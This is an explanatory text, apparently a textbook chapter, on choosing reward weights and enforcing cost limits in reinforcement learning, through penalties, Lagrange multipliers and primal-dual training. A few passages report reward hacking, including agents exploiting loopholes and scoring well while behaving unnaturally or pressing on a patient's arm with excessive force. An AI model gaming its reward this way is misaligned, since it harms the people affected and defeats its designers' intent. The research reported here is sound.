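Designers often choose weights by training a system, watching what it does and changing the numbers. Knox and colleagues learned how researchers had designed the reward functions in eight of the papers they reviewed. In all eight, the researchers had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the system behaved satisfactorily.

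Knox and colleagues object that this fits the weights to one learning algorithm and one length of training. Designers often keep the trial runs short and then train the final system for longer, which gives it time to find loopholes that did not appear in the short runs. If researchers later use the same reward to compare algorithms, the algorithm they tuned it on has an unfair advantage. Changing the weights after watching the system is reasonable when the designer has learned something from its behaviour about what they want, but harder to justify when the only aim is to make a particular algorithm succeed.

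In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth and colleagues found that tuning even four weights by trial and error was surprisingly difficult. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), cite that work on the danger of overfitting a reward function to one algorithm or setting so that it fails in others. They also describe the Hungry-Thirsty task, which practitioners had struggled with. In this task, an agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as much time as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

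Some practitioners who wrote reward functions for this task made the easy mistake of ranking situations by their immediate appeal. A designer might give 1 point for being fed and 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, since an agent that isn't thirsty is ready to eat. The ranking is sensible, but the agent can collect most of the available points by standing next to the water and never eating. The weights need to be right for the total over a whole run, which is hard to judge by looking at one situation at a time.

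Language models can now do much of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods, most of which have a language model write a reward function as code, train policies on it and revise the code based on the results. In one round of a button-pressing task, the model wrote eight reward functions, and the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. Writing and testing several candidates is therefore very useful, at least when the designer has a reliable test.

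Each further round helped less, probably because these rounds mostly adjusted the reward's coefficients rather than its structure. The experiments also tested 30 refinements to the process, such as showing the model the environment's source code or having it write fewer candidates in later rounds. Only four clearly helped, all of them simple, such as summarising the feedback and keeping the best version of a policy found during training.

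A good score did not guarantee good behaviour. On two tasks that required a simulated humanoid to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The naturalness ratings are weak evidence because only two people rated the videos and both were among the researchers, but the simulator measured the force.

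### Checking weights against expert comparisons

An expert who can't put a number on an accident can usually say which of two drives was better. The designer can collect such judgements and check whether a proposed reward function ranks the drives in the same way, without training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues turned this check into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, where a trajectory is the record of one run:

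score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car whose reward function assigns 10 to a successful drive, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above parking, though most people would rather park. The gamble and the three certain outcomes form six pairs, and the reward function ranks five of them as most people would. Its score is the number of correctly ranked pairs minus the number of incorrectly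 ranked pairs, divided by the total, which is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

The example also shows how comparisons can set a weight. To rank parking above the gamble, the crash penalty has to be greater than 90. Every penalty above 90 fits this comparison perfectly, so the comparison sets only a minimum. If the expert would also accept a drive with a 1% chance of a crash, the penalty has to be below 990. Each comparison between a risky drive and a safe alternative narrows the range, so the expert's answers to simple questions can locate the indifference point.

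The score has a serious weakness as a safety check because it counts all pairs equally. With 148 comparisons, a reward function that gets one pair wrong still scores about 0.99, even if its one error is to rank a fatal crash above a delay. A designer should check which pairs it gets wrong as well as how many.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions for the Hungry-Thirsty task. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the score. The expert's preferences came from the task's measure of success, so they were less noisy than real human judgements would be.

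In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. The weights covered distance from the pad, speed, tilt, contact with the ground, use of the main engine, use of the side engines, crashing and landing safely. An expert had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants could watch 15 of the pairs. All participants saw the total reward that their weights gave to each clip, and six also saw the alignment score, which updated after every change.

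The researchers then trained agents on each person's final weights and measured how often the agents landed on the pad. The average success rate was 0.63 for people who had the score and 0.20 for people who didn't. The individual results show how uneven this was:

| Group | Success rate for each participant |
|---|---|
| Without the score | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.992 |
| With the score | 0, 0.168, 0.6, 0.992, 1, 1 |

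With groups this small, one person can change the result a great deal. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether the score helps. A two-sided test, which also checks whether it does harm, would roughly double the value to 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is encouraging but needs to be confirmed in a larger study.

Participants chose very different weights. Their rewards for a safe landing ranged from 5 to 10,000, and one person without the score gave the lander 20 points for crashing. Tuning was also laborious. People made an average of 50 adjustments without the score and 44 with it, though one person made only five and another made 89.

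A high alignment score didn't ensure success either. One participant's weights scored 0.68 and never produced a landing on the pad, while another's scored 0.62 and produced one every time. A third participant gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. Those weights agreed well with the expert, at 0.73, but the agents succeeded only 16.8% of the time, probably because they rarely landed by luck and so had little to learn from. The score measures whether the weights describe the task well, but an algorithm may still be unable to learn from them.

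### Learning the weights, and a case from racing

Muslimani and colleagues went on to have a computer find the weights that best match the expert's comparisons. Training can't easily maximise the original score, because it jumps whenever a pair changes order and is flat everywhere else. They replaced it with a smooth version, which is the average over all pairs of

y · tanh(α · (G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two runs, and y is 1 if the expert preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and α controls how sharply. As α grows, the average approaches the original score.

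Cross-entropy, the usual method, keeps making large changes to the weights when the predicted ranking of a pair strongly disagrees with its label, so a few labelling mistakes can distort the result. With the smooth score, these changes shrink as the disagreement grows, which is useful if the expert made a slip but could also lead training to disregard a correct judgement about a rare accident. In Lunar Lander, weights learned from the 148 comparisons with the smooth score gave a success rate of 0.70, against 0.50 for cross-entropy, but the difference was not statistically significant. The simulation's standard reward function achieved 1.00, so the learned weights did not capture everything in a well-designed reward.

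The racing game Gran Turismo is a more practical case, because a driver who avoids all contact may never overtake. In 2022 Wurman and colleagues at Sony AI published the racing agent Gran Turismo Sophy, which beat champion human players. Muslimani and colleagues trained new agents on a reward based largely on Sophy's. Their reward penalises a collision in proportion to the square of the difference in velocity between the two cars, so doubling the difference quadruples the penalty. Its standard version weights collisions and overtaking at 0.5 each and progress along the track at 1.

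Experts watched 79 recorded drives and ranked them from aggressive to timid, which produced 118 comparisons. The researchers learned one pair of weights for each style and left the other weights alone:

| Style | Overtaking weight | Collision weight |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Timid | 0 | 2.4 |
| Aggressive | 2.7 | Nearly 0 |

They then raced each agent from last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, using all 552 cars. The timid agents collided less, left the track less, attempted fewer overtakes and finished in worse positions than the standard agents. The aggressive agents collided more and left the track more than the standard agents, but didn't attempt significantly more overtakes. They also didn't finish in significantly better positions, since heavy contact can spin a car round and running off the track slows it down. Both weights changed at once, so the experiment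 can't isolate the effect of the collision penalty. The results do suggest that making the agents more cautious than the standard setting worsened their finishing positions, while making them more aggressive brought no improvement.

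## Adding a penalty with a fixed weight

Once the designer has a weight, they must choose the form of the penalty. With the linear penalty, R(π) − w · C(π), raising the weight lowers the score of each of the delivery robot's routes in proportion to that route's mean cost.

| Weight | Fast road | Narrow alley | Slow road | Stay parked | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 4.75 | 0 | Fast road |
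| 1.43 | 4.29 | 3.14 | 4.29 | 0 | Fast and slow tie |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | Slow road |
| 12 | −38 | −18 | −1 | 0 | Stay parked |

The fast road scores highest until the weight reaches about 1.43, where 10 − 4w equals 5 − 0.5w. The slow road scores highest from there up to 10, and above 10 the robot stays parked. The alley never scores highest, because it beats the slow road only at weights below 0.67 and the fast road only at weights above 2. Yet if the designer's limit is a mean cost of 2, the alley is the best single option, because the fast road breaks that limit and the slow road earns 5, less than the alley's 6.

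The gap comes from the shape of the trade-off curve, which shows the best reward attainable at each level of cost. A straight line from the slow road (cost 0.5, reward 5) to the fast road (cost 4, reward 10) passes through a reward of 7.14 at a cost of 2, and the alley lies below that line. Whatever the weight, either the slow road or the fast road scores higher than any point below the line, so a linear penalty can't select the alley.

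### A multiplier as the price of a limit

The robot can reach the line if it chooses its route at random before each trip. If it takes the fast road with probability 3/7 and the slow road otherwise, its mean cost is 2 and its mean reward is 7.14. This mixture has a higher mean reward than the alley at the same mean cost, but it wrecks the robot on 2% of trips, which the alley never does.

If the designer raises the limit from 2 to 3, the robot can take the fast road more often, and its best mean reward rises from 7.14 to 8.57. Lowering the limit from 2 to 1 reduces the best mean reward to 5.71. The best mean reward therefore rises by 1.43 for each unit added to the limit, and this rate is the limit's Lagrange multiplier.

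| Limit on mean cost | Best mixture | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | Parked and slow road | 10 |
| 0.5 to 4 | Slow road and fast road | 1.43 |
| Above 4 | Fast road only | 0 |

With the linear penalty, the robot switched routes at weights of 1.43 and 10. These weights equal the two rates at which reward rises as the cost limit is raised, because under a weight w, another unit of cost is worth incurring only if it brings in more than w units of reward. Once the limit is above 4, raising it further adds no reward, because the robot would take the fast road even without a limit.

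Sometimes a designer can use the price as the weight and get the right answer. Suppose a robot can adjust its speed, and a speed with cost C earns a reward of 4√C, so each extra unit of cost adds less reward than the one before. For a cost limit of 4, the price is 1. With a weight of 1, the penalised score 4√C − C is highest at a cost of exactly 4, and with a weight of 2 the penalised score is highest at a cost of 1. In this example, each limit has a different weight that puts the highest score at that limit. Ramirez and colleagues prove a general version of this for convex problems, in which an extra unit of cost never adds more reward than the one before.

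The right weight doesn't guarantee that the delivery robot learns the right policy. At a weight of 1.43, the fast road, the slow road and every mixture of the two all score 4.29. Training could end with any of them, including the policy that always takes the fast road and reaches twice the limit. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), calls the belief that the right multiplier solves the problem the "scalarization fallacy". When training maximises a single reward, at least one of the best policies never randomises. The best policy under a limit may have to randomise, so a policy can be optimal for the combined reward and still be wrong for the original problem.

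Banning randomness doesn't make the problem easier, because even checking whether any non-random policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The post notes that people may object to a website or a car that acts randomly, since its decisions are harder to explain and reproduce. But a policy needs very little randomness. With one limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one situation.

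### A problem that no weight can solve

Ramirez and colleagues give a small example in which every weight fails. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. As x grows, cos x falls from 1 to 0 and sin x rises from 0 to 1. If the limit is 0.6, the best x is about 0.64, where sin x is 0.6 and cos x is 0.8.

The penalised version minimises cos x + c · sin x for a fixed weight c:

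| Weight c | Chosen x | cos x (lower is better) | sin x (limit 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | π/2 | 0 | 1, breaks the limit |
| Exactly 1 | 0 or π/2 | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Above 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, far below the limit |

No weight produces the correct answer, x = 0.64. Raising the limit from 0.60 to 0.61 lowers the best cos x by about 0.0075, and the exact rate at 0.60 is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Using that rate as the weight doesn't help. At c = 0.75, the penalised sum is 1.25 at the correct answer, which is higher than at any other x, so the correct answer is the worst choice under the penalised objective.

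The cause is increasing returns. Each equal rise in sin x produces a larger fall in cos x than the last, so at any fixed weight the optimum is at one end of the range. The robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. Moving from the slow road to the alley gains 0.67 units of reward per unit of cost, while moving from the alley to the fast road gains 2.

Ramirez and colleagues point out that a designer can't easily check for this in advance, because finding the shape of the curve near the limit requires solving the constrained problem. Neural networks rarely satisfy the convexity condition that would rule this out. The example proves that a weighted sum can miss the answer, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real networks.

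### Penalties that depend on the limit

A designer who knows the limit can put it in the penalty, so that only cost above the limit loses points:

score = R(π) − w · max(0, C(π) − d)

With a limit d of 2, the fast road exceeds the limit by 2 and scores 10 − 2w. The other options have no excess, so they keep their full rewards of 6, 5 and 0. At any weight above 2, the alley has the highest score among the four single options. The linear penalty did not select the alley because it also penalised the cost that the limit allows.

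Mathematicians call this an exact penalty because, above a certain finite weight, the best solution meets the limit exactly. If the robot can randomise, the weight only has to exceed 1.43, the Lagrange multiplier for the limit, and the best policy is then the mixture with a mean cost of 2. At lower weights, breaking the limit gains more reward than the penalty takes away, so the robot takes the fast road every time.

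The penalty has a sharp corner at the limit because each unit of cost above the limit adds w to the penalty, while cost below it adds nothing. During training, the algorithm estimates the policy's average cost and subtracts w · c from the reward at each step only while that average is above the limit.

The designer also has to decide whether to measure the excess on the mean cost or on each trip. The fast road's mean cost is 4, which is 2 over the limit of 2. But 4% of its trips cost 100, which is 98 over the limit, so its average excess per trip is 0.04 × 98 = 3.92. The slow road also has an excess on this measure, of 0.49. Measuring each trip is stricter because trips under the limit can't make up for trips over it.

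A quadratic penalty squares the excess:

score = R(π) − w · max(0, C(π) − d)²

This removes the corner, which makes training smoother, but the robot now loses hardly any points for a small excess. An excess of 0.1 counts as 0.01 and an excess of 2 counts as 4. The robot that can randomise will therefore always go slightly over the limit, by about 0.71 / w. Raising the weight shrinks the excess without removing it.

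A barrier keeps the policy inside the limit by adding a term that falls towards minus infinity as the remaining room disappears:

score = R(π) + m · log(d − C(π))

The number m sets the strength of the barrier, and a smaller m lets the policy get closer to the limit. Training has to start from a policy that is already inside the limit, such as staying parked. A barrier also rules out the alley, because its mean cost is exactly at the limit of 2. The true mean cost is usually unknown, and if an estimate from a few trips is above the limit, the logarithm is undefined.

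For the robot that can mix the fast and slow roads, with a limit of 2, the three forms lead to these mean costs:

| Penalty | Setting | Mean cost of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Excess | w = 1 | 4 |
| Excess | w = 2 or more | 2 |
| Quadratic | w = 1 | 2.71 |
| Quadratic | w = 10 | 2.07 |
| Quadratic | w = 100 | 2.007 |
| Barrier | m = 1 | 1.3 |
| Barrier | m = 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Barrier | m = 0.01 | 1.993 |

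Ramirez and colleagues criticise fixed weights in the linear form, but they regard penalties on violations of a limit as a sound way to solve constrained problems.

### How large a weight guarantees the limit

The exact penalty works only if the weight is large enough, and the designer usually doesn't know the price of the limit beforehand. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, give a weight that is always sufficient. Their work concerns language models with a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm, but the theorem is general. If no reward is larger than Rmax, and the weight on the excess is at least

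w = Rmax / e

then the policy with the best penalised score exceeds the limit by at most e. It also earns at least as much reward as the best policy that fully respects the limit.

A policy that exceeds the limit by more than e receives a penalty greater than w · e, which is at least Rmax. Its reward is at most Rmax, so its score is below zero. A policy that respects the limit has no penalty, so its score equals its reward. As long as that reward is zero or more, a policy with such a violation can't be the best.

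The theorem allows negative rewards, but its proof works only if some compliant policy has a non-negative reward. If rewards range from −Rmax to Rmax, the same argument requires a weight of 2 · Rmax / e. The delivery robot's rewards range from 0 to 10, so the original formula applies. To keep the robot's excess within 0.1, the formula gives a weight of 10 / 0.1 = 100. A weight just above 2 is enough to select the alley, so the guaranteed weight is about fifty times larger than necessary. Halving the permitted excess would double the guaranteed weight.

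Large weights can make training unstable. While the policy is over the limit, the penalty far outweighs the reward, and each update is a large step towards lower cost. Once the policy is under the limit, the penalty vanishes and the reward pushes the policy back over. Unless the updates are very small, the policy may keep crossing the limit without settling.

A large weight also magnifies errors in the estimated cost. Suppose the limit is 0.5, exactly the slow road's true mean cost, and training estimates the mean cost from batches of 100 trips. About 39% of batches will contain at least one wreck. A single wreck puts the estimate at 1, and a weight of 100 turns the apparent excess of 0.5 into a penalty of 50, ten times the road's reward. Training therefore often pushes the policy away from the slow road and towards staying parked, even though the policy meets the limit.

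Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate weight by experiment instead of using the guaranteed weight. They found that a weight of 30 kept every response within the safe range but made many less helpful. The theorem describes the best possible policy for the penalised objective, and training a large model may not find that policy. The theorem also limits only the average cost, so individual responses can still be harmful.

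### What a single reward can express

Every penalty here assigns each policy a single number, but only the linear penalty can be written directly as an ordinary per-step reward, r − w · c. The excess penalty depends on the average over many runs, which can't be calculated from a single step. This difference matters in a long-running dispute about whether one reward signal is enough to describe any goal.

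Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. They say a reward expresses a goal if it ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does. Their main theorem is that a single reward of this kind can express a goal that combines several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards does too.

"Maximise reward, subject to a limit on cost" is one of them. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a limit that every policy meets or none does. Ranking goals strictly by priority and judging a policy by the lowest of its rewards are also impossible in general.

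In the delivery robot example with a limit of 2, the designer prefers the alley to both the slow road and the fast road, but prefers the mixture of those two roads, with its reward of 7.14, to the alley. Under a single reward, a mixture's value is the average of its parts' values, so if the alley outranks both roads, it must also outrank every mixture of them. No assignment of points to the routes can therefore produce the designer's ranking.

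Skalse and Abate concede that the result depends on what counts as expressing a goal. If the designer only needs one particular policy to score highest, and that policy uses no randomness or memory, there is always a reward that works. The designer could give 1 point for the alley and 0 for everything else, but they would have to know already that the alley was the answer. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter test because training rarely finds the very best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

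*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes a broader case against single rewards. It replies to David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, who had argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. They defended using a single reward because it can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and because a method for the general problem also solves the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted combinations miss some of the best trade-offs, as with the alley. They also regard a single reward as the special case, since a method built for several rewards can handle one, but not the reverse. A system that learns about each objective separately can also adapt quickly when priorities change, because it doesn't have to relearn the effects of its actions.

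Defenders of the single reward can fairly reply that the goals it can't express may be unreasonable. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that a single reward can express any preference that satisfies five axioms, four of them from the standard theory of rational choice. One of those four, independence, requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third option. Preferences that include a limit on average cost can violate this axiom.

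The robot's limit of 2 applies to its average cost. The slow road is better than the fast road because the fast road breaks the limit. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin before each trip, stays parked on heads and takes its usual road on tails. It then averages a reward of 2.5 and a cost of 0.25 with the slow road, or a reward of 5 and a cost of 2 with the fast road. The fast road now just meets the limit and is the better choice, even though it is no safer when the robot takes it.

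Whether this is irrational depends on why the limit exists. If the cost is money from a yearly repair budget, days spent parked free up funds for riskier trips, and the reversal makes sense. If the limit exists because a 4% chance of a wreck is too dangerous for people nearby, a coin toss shouldn't make the trip acceptable. The designer should then limit the risk of each trip, as with the stricter limits in the earlier section on measurement.

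A second reply is that separate objectives still have to be combined into a single number. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, argue for keeping several objectives and combining them with a formula other than a plain weighted sum. A commenter objected that this is still one objective, only more complicated. The commenter is right, and the same is true of the excess penalty. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because their theorem covers only rewards given step by step, not every formula that yields a number.

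The same commenter saw two advantages in keeping the objectives separate. People can inspect each value, and they can change the formula while the system is running. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that separate objectives still need a common scale, or one will dominate the rest. A designer who uses multiple rewards therefore still has to choose weights.

### The cost of searching for a weight, and the case for fixed weights

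Even when some weight gives the right result, finding it may take several attempts. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted no more than half of its connections to be active. They penalised the share of active connections and tried different weights, narrowing the range of weights after each run until the share was within one percentage point of 50%.

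| Run | Weight | Active connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

Seven runs of about eight minutes each take under an hour, but the same search would take months for a model that takes weeks to train. The number of runs also depends on how exact the designer needs to be. The second and sixth runs both met the limit. The search ended with the seventh, which at 50.5% was slightly over the limit but within the tolerance. Training accuracy stayed between 99.96% and 100% throughout, so using fewer connections than allowed did no visible harm in this case.

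Missing the target had worse consequences in another of their experiments, which sorted 400 points into two classes. The average predicted probability of the first class had to be at least 70%. A weight of 1 left it at 54%, with an accuracy of 99.5%. The next weight they tried, 2.15, raised it to 75% but cut accuracy to 74%, about ten points below the accuracy possible at the 70% limit. At a weight of 4.6, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a suitable weight, but the large jump shows how hard it is to predict the effect of changing the weight.

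A fixed penalty can still be a reasonable choice despite these problems. It fits into ordinary training, adds almost no computation to each step, and avoids the oscillation that can occur when training adjusts the weight itself. Ramirez and colleagues accept that in many applications a little tuning produces an acceptable balance.

The weight often doesn't need to be precise. The delivery robot takes the slow road at any weight between 1.43 and 10, so a rough estimate is enough for a designer who is happy with that result.

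The designer can sometimes choose a sensible weight from the ranges of the terms, without trying out many values. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for search agents, which look up information before answering a question. The main reward scores the answer from 0 to 1, and a second term, also from 0 to 1, gives credit for finding useful material. With a weight of 0.25, the second term can add at most 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. The second term can still reverse smaller differences. An answer scoring 0.6 with full credit for its search gets 0.85 in total, which beats an answer scoring 0.8 with no such credit. The researchers chose a weight before training with it by testing several on thousands of saved runs to see how often the second term changed the ranking.

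## Letting training adjust the weight to meet a stated limit

Once a designer has stated a limit, training can adjust the weight as it goes, so the designer doesn't have to find the right one by hand. A weight adjusted this way is called a multiplier.

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of situations and a set of actions
- the probability of each next situation, which depends only on the current situation and action
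- the probability of starting in each situation, and a discount factor γ
- a reward r for the main task
- one or more costs c, each with its own limit d

To look for the best policy within the limits, training combines reward and cost in an expression called the Lagrangian. With one limit, this is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

Here λ is the multiplier. Training changes the policy to raise L and changes the multiplier to lower it. Mathematicians call the policy the primal variable and the multiplier the dual variable, so the method is known as primal-dual training. It starts with λ at zero and repeats four steps:

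1. Improve the policy, using r − λ · c as the reward at each step.
2. Run the new policy and measure its average total cost C.
3. Add η · (C − d) to λ, where η is a small step size.
4. If λ is now below zero, set it to zero.

Step 3 raises the multiplier if the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. Step 4 is needed because a negative multiplier would reward the system for causing harm. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, a fixed weight is the special case in which η is zero.

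The multiplier λ has to change gradually. For any one policy, L is a straight line in λ, so L is always lowest when λ is either zero or the largest value allowed. Yu and colleagues (2026) call this response "bang-bang" in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

### The delivery robot under a limit of 2

Suppose the delivery robot's mean cost must not exceed 2 and the step size is 0.1. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the robot finds the best route for each multiplier and measures the mean cost exactly. In the first eight rounds the robot takes the fast road, and each round adds 0.1 × (4 − 2) = 0.2 to the multiplier. By the ninth round the multiplier is 1.6 and the slow road scores higher. Each round on the slow road subtracts 0.1 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.15. From then on, training repeats a cycle of seven rounds:

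| Multiplier | Fast road's score | Slow road's score | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 3.60 | 4.20 | Slow road |
| 1.45 | 4.20 | 4.28 | Slow road |
| 1.30 | 4.80 | 4.35 | Fast road |
| 1.50 | 4.00 | 4.25 | Slow road |
| 1.35 | 4.60 | 4.33 | Fast road |
| 1.55 | 3.80 | 4.23 | Slow road |
| 1.40 | 4.40 | 4.30 | Fast road |

The multiplier stays near 1.43, the value at which the two roads score equally. The robot takes the fast road in 3/7 of the rounds and the slow road in 4/7, as in the best mixture from the previous section, so over the cycle its average reward is 7.14 and its average cost is 2.

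The average cost meets the limit because the multiplier adds up the excess cost from every round. After T rounds, the average excess is at most λ / (ηT). In this example λ never goes above 1.6, so after 1,000 rounds the average excess is at most 0.016.

A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 1.43 but doesn't stop the robot from switching roads. It also delays the first switch. With a step size of 0.001, the robot would take the fast road for the first 715 rounds.

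### Why randomised policies close the gap

At a multiplier of 1.43, the Lagrangian is 10 − 1.43 × 2 = 7.14 for the fast road and 5 + 1.43 × 1.5 = 7.14 for the slow road. Any other multiplier would raise the larger of these two values above 7.14. The best single route within the limit earns 6, so the penalised and constrained problems have different answers. The difference of 1.14 is the duality gap. Randomising closes the gap, because a robot that chooses its road at random, in the proportions above, earns 7.14 within the limit.

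*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) states the general result that there is no duality gap if the system can use any randomised policy and at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare. A neural network can't represent every policy, so in practice a gap may remain.

The same conditions put a ceiling on the right multiplier:

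λ ≤ (best reward within the limit − reward of the safe policy) / (room to spare)

For the delivery robot, staying parked earns 0 and leaves room of 2, so the multiplier's ceiling is 7.14 / 2 = 3.57. The designer doesn't know the 7.14 in advance but can use the highest possible reward, 10, instead, which gives a looser ceiling of 5. A multiplier that climbs far beyond its ceiling is a sign of trouble.

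### Why the last policy can break the limit

If the delivery robot's training stops on a fast-road round, its final policy has a mean cost of twice the limit. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, explain that the usual proofs for primal-dual training cover a mixture of all the policies that training produced, each equally likely to be selected, rather than the final policy.

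Using the mixture means storing every policy and drawing one at random each time the system runs. The limit then holds only on average over the draws, and any one policy may break it badly. A company that drew a single policy and installed it in all its robots could put its whole fleet on the fast road.

In principle, the designer can replace the mixture with one policy that randomises as it acts. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) cites a theorem that such a policy exists under mild conditions. In situation s, it takes action a with probability

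x(s, a) / (the sum of x(s, b) over all actions b)

where x(s, a) is how often the mixture is in situation s and takes action a, with later steps discounted. For the delivery robot, this gives the fast road a probability of 3/7. The calculation is straightforward when the situations can be listed, but hardly possible when they are camera images.

Lu and colleagues instead change the objective so that training can settle on a randomised policy. They add a bonus for randomness, measured by entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy then changes smoothly with the multiplier instead of jumping from one road to the other. If the robot has only the fast and slow roads, and the bonus has a strength of 1, the best policy takes the fast road with probability

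1 / (1 + e^(3.5λ − 5))

This equals 3/7 when λ is about 1.51, and training can stay at that value. On a similar problem with two options, Lu and colleagues found that a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while their method converged to the best reward without exceeding the cost limit.

The number of policy updates needed to bring the final policy within an error of ε provably grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. An earlier method that also avoided unrealistic assumptions about the starting situation had a bound of 1/ε^10, or about 1,000 times as many updates per halving. The proofs cover policies stored as tables or built from simple linear functions, but not the deep neural networks that most practical systems use.

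### Damping the multiplier

A second kind of oscillation arises because a real policy takes many updates to change. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost reaches the limit, and it continues to push the cost lower. By the time the multiplier has fallen, the policy has become too cautious, and the cost then climbs back over the limit.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compared this with a problem in control engineering. The ordinary update is "integral" control, which responds only to the sum of past errors. Engineers usually add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. The multiplier becomes

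λ = K₁ · (sum of past excesses) + K₂ · (current excess) + K₃ · (latest change in cost)

with negative values again set to zero. Suppose K₂ is 0.5 and the limit is 2. At a cost of 4, the proportional term adds 1 to the multiplier. At a cost of 3 it adds 0.5, and at the limit it adds nothing. If the cost drops to 1, it subtracts 0.5, which offsets some of the pressure that has built up in the sum.

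The augmented Lagrangian method gets a similar effect by adding a quadratic penalty. The total penalty for another unit of cost is then λ + w · (C − d), or zero if that is negative. A quadratic penalty alone always leaves some excess, as the previous section showed, but here the multiplier gradually replaces the quadratic penalty, which removes the excess. For a robot that can mix the two roads, with w = 1 and a multiplier of 0, the best policy has a mean cost of 3.43, which is 1.43 over the limit. Adding w times that excess to the multiplier brings it to 1.43, and the best policy then has a mean cost of exactly 2.

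Ramirez and colleagues note that using only the integral and proportional terms is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method. They tested these updates on minimising cos x with a limit on sin x, a problem no fixed weight can solve. With strong enough damping, training found the right x at all eight limits, from 0.1 to 0.8. Without damping, it either oscillated around the answer or got stuck at one end of the range of x.

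The benefit is less consistent in larger tasks. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between Stooke's method and an undamped one, even after considerable tuning.

### Limiting the size of each update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, works out the best small change to the policy that should keep it within the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified version:

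maximise over Δ:  g · Δ
subject to:  C + b · Δ ≤ d  and  ½ Δ · HΔ ≤ δ

Δ is the change in the policy's parameters. The vectors g and b are estimates of how reward and cost respond to each parameter, and C is the current policy's cost. H measures how much a change in the parameters affects the policy's behaviour, and δ caps that effect. The cap defines a "trust region", within which the estimates should be reasonably accurate. Before accepting a change, the algorithm checks it against the estimated reward and cost and shrinks it if necessary.

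Suppose the delivery robot takes the fast road on 30% of trips, which gives a mean cost of 1.55, and each update can change that share by at most ten percentage points. The first update raises the share to 40% and the mean cost to 1.9. The second raises the share to about 43%, where the mean cost reaches the limit of 2. If the robot started by taking the fast road on every trip, it would need six updates to bring the mean cost down to the limit.

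CPO needs more computation per update than a multiplier, and errors in g, b or C can still push the policy over the limit. In tests on simulated robots, *SteinGate* (2026) found that CPO earned fairly high rewards but spent long stretches of training near or above the limit.

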